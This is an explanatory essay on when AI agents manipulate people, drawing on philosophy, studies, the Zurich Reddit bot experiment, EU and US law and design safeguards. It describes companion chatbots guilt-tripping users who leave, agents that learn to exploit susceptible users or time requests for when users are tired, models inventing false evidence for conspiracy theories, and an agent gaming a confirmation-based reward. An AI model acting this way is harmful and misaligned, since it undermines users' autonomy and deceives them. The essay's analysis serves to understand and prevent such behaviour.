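Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can weigh that fact and resist, but when the influence is hidden, their decision is not fully their own.

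In one example from Susser and colleagues, friends parade fine martinis in front of a martini lover who shouldn't drink. This isn't manipulation, even if the person gives in, because the friends' influence is open. In another example, friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though the person already agreed that drinking was a bad idea.

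An influence can be open even if no one explains the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a graphic health warning can roughly guess who put it there and why. The warning would be hidden influence if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require it, hoping that smokers would drink instead. By this standard, a reminder app that waits for the end of a phone call is influencing the woman openly as long as she assumes that it tries to pick a good moment. If it picked the moment when she is least able to refuse, the influence would probably be hidden, because she would not expect that.

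Open pressure is the most serious problem for this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager is doing, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist open pressure has been coerced, and someone who can resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons.

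That reply is consistent, but it excludes too many cases. One of the companion chatbots in the previous section responded to a user's goodbye by saying that it existed only for them. The hidden-influence account implies that a user who recognised this as a guilt trip and stayed anyway was not manipulated.

### Influence that leads people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting, and manipulation is the attempt to move someone away from these settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. People should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

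This explains how someone can manipulate a person with a true statement. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about losing her job, and Jack reminds her of it while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping her anxiety will make her give in. Susser and colleagues describe a commercial case in which Uber drivers who tried to log off might see that they were $10 away from making $330. The figure could be accurate, but $330 is an arbitrary target and so a poor reason to keep driving.

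The late-night request also fits this account. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Michael Cholbi suggests that wearing down someone's resistance can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

The hardest cases for Noggle's original account are those in which the target makes no error. Suppose a man tells a friend he will end their friendship unless she lends him money. She believes him and lends it because she values the friendship more. This is emotional blackmail, but her beliefs are true and she wants what she has most reason to want.

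*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) argues that such pressure works only when the target acts against their own better judgement. On this account, all manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. This fits a woman who shares her records late at night to stop the requests and regrets it the next morning. It fits less well with a parent who sensibly decides that a month of quiet is worth the cost of a phone.

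### Influence that gets around reason

A third view is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's ability to reason. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) considers this the dominant view among philosophers and argues against it.

Real cases of manipulation often subvert a person's reasoning, but few bypass it entirely, as brainwashing might. In one of Gorin's examples, a 90-year-old patient demands a scarce treatment that her doctor doesn't want to give her. The doctor could say that 90% of patients survive it, but instead says that 10% do not, and she decides it is too risky. Both statements are true, and the doctor chose the one that would exploit a flaw in how people handle numbers.

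In Gorin's main counterexample, Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over carefully and kills himself. James hasn't interfered with his cousin's reasoning, and Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others even by giving them sound arguments. One could answer that James is wicked but not manipulative, but the case still shows that it can be wrong to use a good argument.

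James also treats arguments much as an agent that maximises compliance does. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. Such an agent ranks messages only by how likely the woman is to comply, so it would answer her worry about dizziness honestly only if the honest answer scored highest. A designer can test for this by giving the agent a case in which the dizziness is a dangerous side effect and checking whether its message changes.

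Some definitions of manipulation require intent, which software may not have in the ordinary sense. Susser and colleagues require that someone intend the influence to be hidden, and Noggle requires an attempt to lead someone astray. Nobody told the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment to encourage drug use among susceptible users, so it is unclear whether either definition covers its behavior. The encyclopedia describes Michael Klenk's alternative, which defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. That would cover an agent trained only to get people to comply, and arguably the company that trained it.

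### Applying the accounts to the four uses

The table gives one reading of what each account implies.

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Getting around reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting until she is off the phone | No, if she expects the app to pick its moment | No | No |
| Answering her stated worry | No, if the app's purpose is open | No, if the answer is true and relevant | No |
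| Asking when she is tired | Yes, unless she knows why it asks then | Yes | Yes |
| Building up from small requests | Yes, if she can't see where they lead | Yes, if her earlier agreement gets too much weight | Yes, if it replaces thinking about the last request |

Waiting for the end of a call is acceptable on all the accounts, because it leaves her better able to decide. If the app's settings page said, "We ask when you are most likely to agree," the late-night request would be manipulation on some accounts but not on others. Someone who had read and understood this could no longer complain of hidden influence, but she would be just as tired. Disclosure seems a weak remedy here, because she would need to be alert to use the information, and at that hour she isn't.

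Whether the small requests are manipulative depends more on the details. A physiotherapist who starts with five minutes of exercise and says the aim is thirty is using small steps openly, and each step helps the patient judge the next. The woman's small steps give her no information about whether to share her records. If they work through self-perception, as the foot-in-the-door technique may, she comes to see herself as someone who shares things with her daughter, which is a mistake if she agreed to them only to clear the screen.

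A designer could check whether people still endorse what an agent got them to agree to. Suppose 60 of every 100 users agree to share their records when asked late at night, and 30 of every 100 agree when asked in the morning. The app then asks everyone who agreed to confirm the next morning. If 29 of the 60 late-night users and 28 of the 30 morning users confirm, almost all of the advantage of asking late came from people who didn't confirm. The app should ask for active confirmation, because many people who regret a setting never change it.

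Philosophers are unlikely to settle on one definition of manipulation soon. Noggle and Shlomo Cohen each published a book on it in 2025, and De Marco and Davies announce a debate between them in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. Noggle now defends the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it, and that it isn't even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The encyclopedia also describes Anne Barnhill's more practical view that it is often enough to identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether that feature is a problem. In the late-night request, that feature is her tiredness, whether or not the tactic is called manipulation.

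### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways persuasion can harm someone. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up doing. Process harm is damage to their ability to decide for themselves, caused by the way they were persuaded.

The two can occur separately. An AI might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder. That is outcome harm without process harm. Telling the woman falsely that her doctor is watching the pillbox would be process harm even if the tablet did her good. (The European ban on manipulative AI systems requires both a distorted decision and actual or likely significant harm.)

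El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A company can't easily foresee which will happen, but it can look for deception in what its model writes. The researchers group the ways AI persuades into six mechanisms, which they rank by risk of process harm.

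| Risk | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human or an expert |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, gaslighting, threats |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring the user |
| Intermediate | Altering the choice environment | Defaults, framing, leaving out facts |
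| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to a person's views or mood |

Personalisation ranks lowest because it can be part of good reasoning. An agent that recommends the train might mention its speed to a traveller in a hurry and its low emissions to one who worries about the climate. Each traveller can still judge the reason they are given. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for example by showing which users are anxious enough for fearmongering to work. A compliance model carries the same kind of risk, which depends mostly on the tactics it helps to select.

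El-Sayed and colleagues describe the ranking as inexact and the list as incomplete. They treat timing as a circumstance that affects how susceptible someone is, rather than as a mechanism that an agent can use. This gap matters particularly for agents that model compliance. Software that checks messages for deception or threats would pass "Would you like to share your records with your daughter?" whether the agent sent it at nine in the morning or at eleven at night. It would also pass each of the small requests if it checked them one at a time. To catch these tactics, an inspector needs the agent's messages, its schedule and its reason for choosing each moment.

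El-Sayed and colleagues also argue that process harm makes bad outcomes more likely, because people choose less well when someone exploits their biases. The later Google DeepMind experiments on manipulative tactics suggest that this link is weak, so companies need to measure both process harm and harmful outcomes.

### Does it help that she wants the goal?

The woman installed the app because she wants to take her tablets, but that doesn't justify every way of influencing her to take them. People pay fitness coaches to push them, but El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a coach may both explain the health benefits of exercise and shame clients about their bodies. The clients' wish to get fit doesn't make the shaming acceptable.

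Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. The encyclopedia discusses a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. Most people would probably excuse the friend but think an honest way of helping her would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that the manipulation counts against the act even if other reasons outweigh it.

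There are two main explanations of why it is wrong to manipulate people for their own good. One is that it fails to respect them as people who can decide for themselves. Massimo Renzo, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that even a manipulator who helps someone reach their own goal is imposing an end on them, because the manipulator has decided that they will reach it. The other, which *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) sets out alongside the first, is that outsiders usually know less about a person's life than that person does. This reason is especially strong for the reminder agent, which can detect only whether the box is open, while the woman knows how dizzy she feels on the stairs.

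Gorin describes a case that favours paternalism. A severely depressed patient finds it hard to make the choice that their own considered judgement supports, so a doctor frames the options to lead them to it. The framing compensates for the patient's impairment rather than exploiting it. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation generally leaves people able to choose, and that much of it, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. But the doctor's defence depends on knowing what the patient would want when well. An agent that infers this from a few weeks of taps could easily mistake its maker's goal for the user's considered judgement.

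A safer approach is to ask the user in advance about the method as well as the goal, because consent to one doesn't imply consent to the other. Poker players accept that their opponents will bluff, although they don't share their opponents' goal of winning. The woman shares the app's goal, but she hasn't thereby accepted guilt trips or calls to her daughter. She might allow only some methods, such as three reminders an evening and a call to her daughter only after two missed days. If she asks the app to nag her when she makes excuses, the nagging carries out her own plan. She should still be able to change her mind, because what sounds like an excuse might one day be a serious side effect.

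One rough test of a method is whether it would still work if the agent explained it at the time. The agent could say "I waited until you were off the phone" without harm, but saying "I waited until you were too tired to say no" would probably end the conversation. The test is imperfect, since a surprise party would also fail it, but it separates these two uses of timing, which a compliance estimate does not distinguish.

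Defenders of such methods can reply that the agent has to ask at some time, and any time it picks will affect how likely the person is to agree. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options, similarly argue that a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level.

The encyclopedia's answer is a story about a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview takes advantage of this to knock a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. He could have avoided that push, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the agent has to choose a time, but it doesn't have to choose the one when the woman's judgement is worst. It could use an hour she picked, or a random one. The reply does show that no timing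 is neutral, so a designer can't avoid the question by claiming to have no influence, and has to justify the reason for choosing a particular time.

Companies may already be able to choose such moments. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 report in an Australian newspaper on a leaked Facebook document about working out when users as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "anxious" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting advertisements.

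### The experiment on Reddit

An experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview illustrates the difference between consenting to a goal and consenting to a method. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, writes that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to measure whether the comments could change people's minds. The researchers did not tell the members or the moderators.

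According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the experiment's accounts made more than a thousand comments. Some accounts claimed to belong to a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit* adds that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the arguments.

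The researchers eventually told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators informed the forum's 3.8 million users in April 2025. Many users were angry. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation, and it had broken their rules against undisclosed AI. They wrote that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). They also argued that the study was unnecessary, because OpenAI had done research with the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025).

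The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They had checked each comment for harmful content before posting it. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that they also said they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The university at first stood by the approval, though the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university later promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

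Much of the defence concerned outcomes, while much of the complaint was about what El-Sayed and colleagues call the process. Checking each comment for harmful content could not address the objection to the commenters' false identities. All three accounts of manipulation support that objection, because the influence was hidden, the invented identities gave readers false beliefs, and those beliefs distorted their reasoning. Readers have good reason to give extra weight to an assault survivor's account of assault, but no reason to give it to an account invented by a language model.

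The members had asked people to try to change their minds, so they had consented to something close to the goal. The objection is that they hadn't agreed to argue with machines, to let a bot search their profiles or to take part in an experiment. People in the donation experiment described earlier also didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, but they had signed up for a study.

The best argument for secrecy is that people who expect an AI to persuade them may respond differently, which is a weakness of the election experiments. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission and invited members to join a study in which some replies over the following months would come from an AI, without saying which. Volunteers might have been more suspicious than ordinary members, which would have made the results less realistic. Inventing an assault survivor would still have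 been hard to justify, because consent to read some AI comments doesn't cover false testimony.

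## Which laws, company rules and technical limits apply?

The EU's ban on manipulative AI would probably not have covered the Zurich researchers' comments. The researchers deceived people, but the ban also requires significant harm. The ban is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

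### What the EU already bans

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system that meets three conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
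3. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also distorts behaviour and risks significant harm, whatever technique it uses.

The second condition resembles uplift, since both compare what people decided with what they would have decided otherwise. If a regulator knew how much the vitamin seller described earlier raised subscriptions among anxious customers, they would have good evidence that the agent changed decisions. But sound arguments change decisions too, so the regulator would also have to show that the agent made customers less able to judge the offer.

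Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intends manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to exclude an agent that learned to manipulate by trial and error, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by saying that nobody told the agent to manipulate people.

The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's health or finances, and states that harm can build up over time. It also states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not harmful manipulation in itself. The European Commission interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) noted of the draft, so a court could disagree with them. The table gives one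 reading of how the conditions apply to the agents discussed so far.

| Use | Technique or vulnerability | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder app waits until a phone call ends | None | No | No | No |
| Reminder app asks for permission to share records when the user is tired | Arguably manipulative | Yes | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Sales agent frightens customers into buying vitamins | Manipulative | Yes | Usually too small | Probably not |
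| Sales agent steers people in debt to loans they can't repay | Economic situation | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Companion chatbot makes an adult feel guilty for leaving | Manipulative | Yes | Not from one goodbye | Unclear |
| Companion chatbot makes a lonely child dependent on it | Age | Yes | Yes, if the child's health suffers | Probably |

The harm condition decides most of these cases. It excludes the late-night request and the vitamins because each person loses too little, even if the company does the same thing to a million people. AI companions are harder to judge because their harm may take months to appear. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

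The Act also largely exempts training. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a product's release, except for tests in the real world. A company can therefore reward an agent for getting simulated users to comply, and the bans apply only once the agent interacts with real people.

National authorities enforce the bans. Since August 2025 they have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a €5 million fine in Italy against the companion app Replika under a separate law, the EU's data-protection law (GDPR), in a case about age checks.

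A simpler rule may affect sales agents more. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. In the 2019 sales experiment described earlier, telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to an AI cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers are more used to AI now, so the drop may well be smaller today.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

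EU consumer law already prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the main directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the directive predates the data and attention economy. The proposal is not yet law. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements.

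Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes a blacklist of ten practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The blacklist would probably cover an app that keeps asking the woman to share her pillbox records after she has refused. It might also cover a companion that pleads with a user who has said goodbye. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so nobody would have to show that the user bought anything.

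The proposal is less clear about timing persuasion for when someone is weakest. Sibony and colleagues welcome that it recognises personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, as a source of vulnerability. But the text quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog requires a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Ordinary late-night tiredness might not qualify, although a compliance model is well suited to detecting it. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising omits this ban and covers only profiling of known minors and the use of sensitive data.

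Article 17 mostly requires companies to provide an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain interactions with AI. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports another reason given by the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who said that many adults like streaks for exercise or language learning. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners.

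People hooked by a feature such as a streak find it hard to turn off, which is a reason to leave such features off by default. Virkkunen's example is fair, since the woman might want a streak for her tablets, but she could turn it on in a few seconds.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would give children stronger protection. It would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a company could test for harm that emerges only over time. One possible approach is to compare chatbot versions over four weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did, but they studied adults, and a trial to find out whether a chatbot makes children dependent would be hard to justify.

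### Rules in the United States

The main federal tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive or unfair commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

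The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a small harm to many people as a substantial injury. If an agent frightens a million customers into spending $10 each on vitamins they don't need, the total loss is $10 million, although no single customer suffers what the EU would call significant harm. The company would probably reply that customers could have avoided the loss by saying no. The FTC would then need evidence that the agent had lied or made refusing harder.

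Some states have more specific rules. A California law from 2019 forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind that user to take a break at least every three hours. New York requires a similar procedure for users at risk and requires operators to remind every user regularly that the companion is not human.

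Mills also lists Connecticut's SB 5 and notes that people can sue under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator to act. AI companion companies have settled five wrongful-death cases, and the FTC has received a 67-page complaint, but neither the settlements nor the complaint establishes what the law requires.

Neither the California nor the New York companion law directly limits emotional pressure on adults who try to leave a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found such pressure in five of six companion apps. A reminder every three hours would come too late in most of the conversations they studied, which lasted about 15 minutes.

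### What developers promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds that are meant to trigger extra safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) called this threshold exploratory when it published the experiments on manipulative tactics described earlier. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still lists it among the misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, approves of most of the changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

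A threshold for exceptional capability is suited to the risk that someone will use a powerful model to sway an election. It is less suited to the risk that an agent will learn to exploit a few of its users, because Williams and colleagues produced that behaviour in a model with only eight billion parameters.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so its approach to persuasion may change. The rewrite began because a model came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold, which has little to do with persuasion.

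Published rules for model behaviour address everyday influence more directly. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by psychological manipulation or selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is similar to the earlier test of whether a method would still work if the agent explained it.

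Models don't always follow such rules. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed four leading models to argue for conspiracy theories and gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, and 41% of its claims were false. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also usually complied, and more than 80% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and lowered people's belief by 14 points on a 100-point scale. A developer can therefore build a model that usually resists such instructions, but the other three developers had not done so.

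### Telling a model to be accurate

Costello and colleagues also tested a much simpler safeguard. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, discussed it with a model that argued for or against it, and rated their belief in it before and after the conversation. The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
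|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by about two-thirds and had little effect on the model's ability to correct false beliefs. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, belief rose by about 7.6 points, which is 64% of the usual effect. The combined average is a rise of 0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.3 points, close to the measured 4.6.

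In the *Science* study described earlier, telling GPT-4o to emphasise facts made it less accurate, so a designer's instruction should ask for accuracy, not just more facts.

Corrections also worked. After the first study, participants had a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims one by one, and their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from researchers who knew that the model had misled people. A company that profits from a false belief has little reason to correct it, and users may not look for a correction. In the first study, people rated the model's arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against it.

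The main gap is that a model can mislead people with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". In the second study, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. A reminder agent could palter by truthfully telling the woman that most people on her tablet never feel dizzy, while leaving out that those who do should call their doctor. Checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong, so an inspector would have to look for what she needed to know but wasn't told.

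### Changing the reward and the user model

Designers can also reward an agent for what people later endorse instead of what they first accept. In the earlier record-sharing example, 29 of the 60 users who agreed late at night later confirmed their choice, as did 28 of the 30 who agreed in the morning. An agent that earns a point for each confirmation would score 29 at night and 28 in the morning, so it would still ask at night. If it also loses a point for each person who agreed but didn't later confirm, it would score 29 − 31 = −2 at night and 28 − 2 = 26 in the morning, so it would ask in the morning.

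This safeguard depends on people being able to recognise a bad decision the next day. But in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, most people whose financial adviser had a hidden goal called the adviser helpful. An agent might also learn to influence the later judgement, for example by sending a reassuring message just before it asks for confirmation. Someone other than the agent should therefore ask for confirmation, and for some decisions the designer should look at results, such as whether a customer still uses what they bought.

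Capping the number of requests an agent can make keeps it from wearing someone down by nagging. But an agent that may ask only once a day has more reason to pick the moment when the person is least able to refuse, so the cap works better if the user also chooses the hours when the agent may ask. The cap doesn't restrict the content of the messages, and five apps limited to three requests each can still send fifteen in total.

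Another option is to keep sensitive traits, such as anxiety or debt, out of the user model, but the agent may still infer them from other data. Suppose 10% of users are anxious, and 60% of anxious users write to the app late at night, compared with 15% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a late-night message raises the chance that its sender is anxious from 10% to 31%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises it to 64%. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model still found susceptible users after the researchers removed the obvious hints.

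Leaving out sensitive data can also make an agent less useful. The woman's dizziness is health information, but it is also the information the reminder agent most needs. It may be better to restrict how the agent uses such data than whether it stores it. A rule could let the agent use her dizziness to suggest that she talk to her pharmacist, but not to decide when she is easiest to persuade.

She could check this more easily if the app showed her its user model. The GDPR already gives people the right to see personal data about them and correct mistakes. If the app shows that she is "75% likely to have forgotten", she can reply that she remembers but feels dizzy, which would also help the agent. She could correct an explicit belief this way, but not a neural network's list of numbers. A language model may keep no profile and instead infer her fears during a conversation and act on them in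 its next reply. Many users would also never open the page that shows their user model.

Auditors can look for unfair treatment without seeing inside the model by comparing its replies to matched customers, as Jiang and colleagues did. By the standard sample-size formula, an auditor would need nearly 400 conversations of each kind to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often the agent pushes the company's product, and about 39,000 of each to detect a rise from 50% to 51%. A program can write that many messages cheaply, but the auditor has to guess which difficulties to test.

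An agent can have good reason to treat customers differently. For example, it should probably explain a loan more slowly to a customer who says they find contracts confusing. To tell help from exploitation, the auditor also needs to know which customers ended up with a loan they couldn't repay. An agent that misleads every customer in the same way, using only true statements, would pass both this audit and a fact-check.
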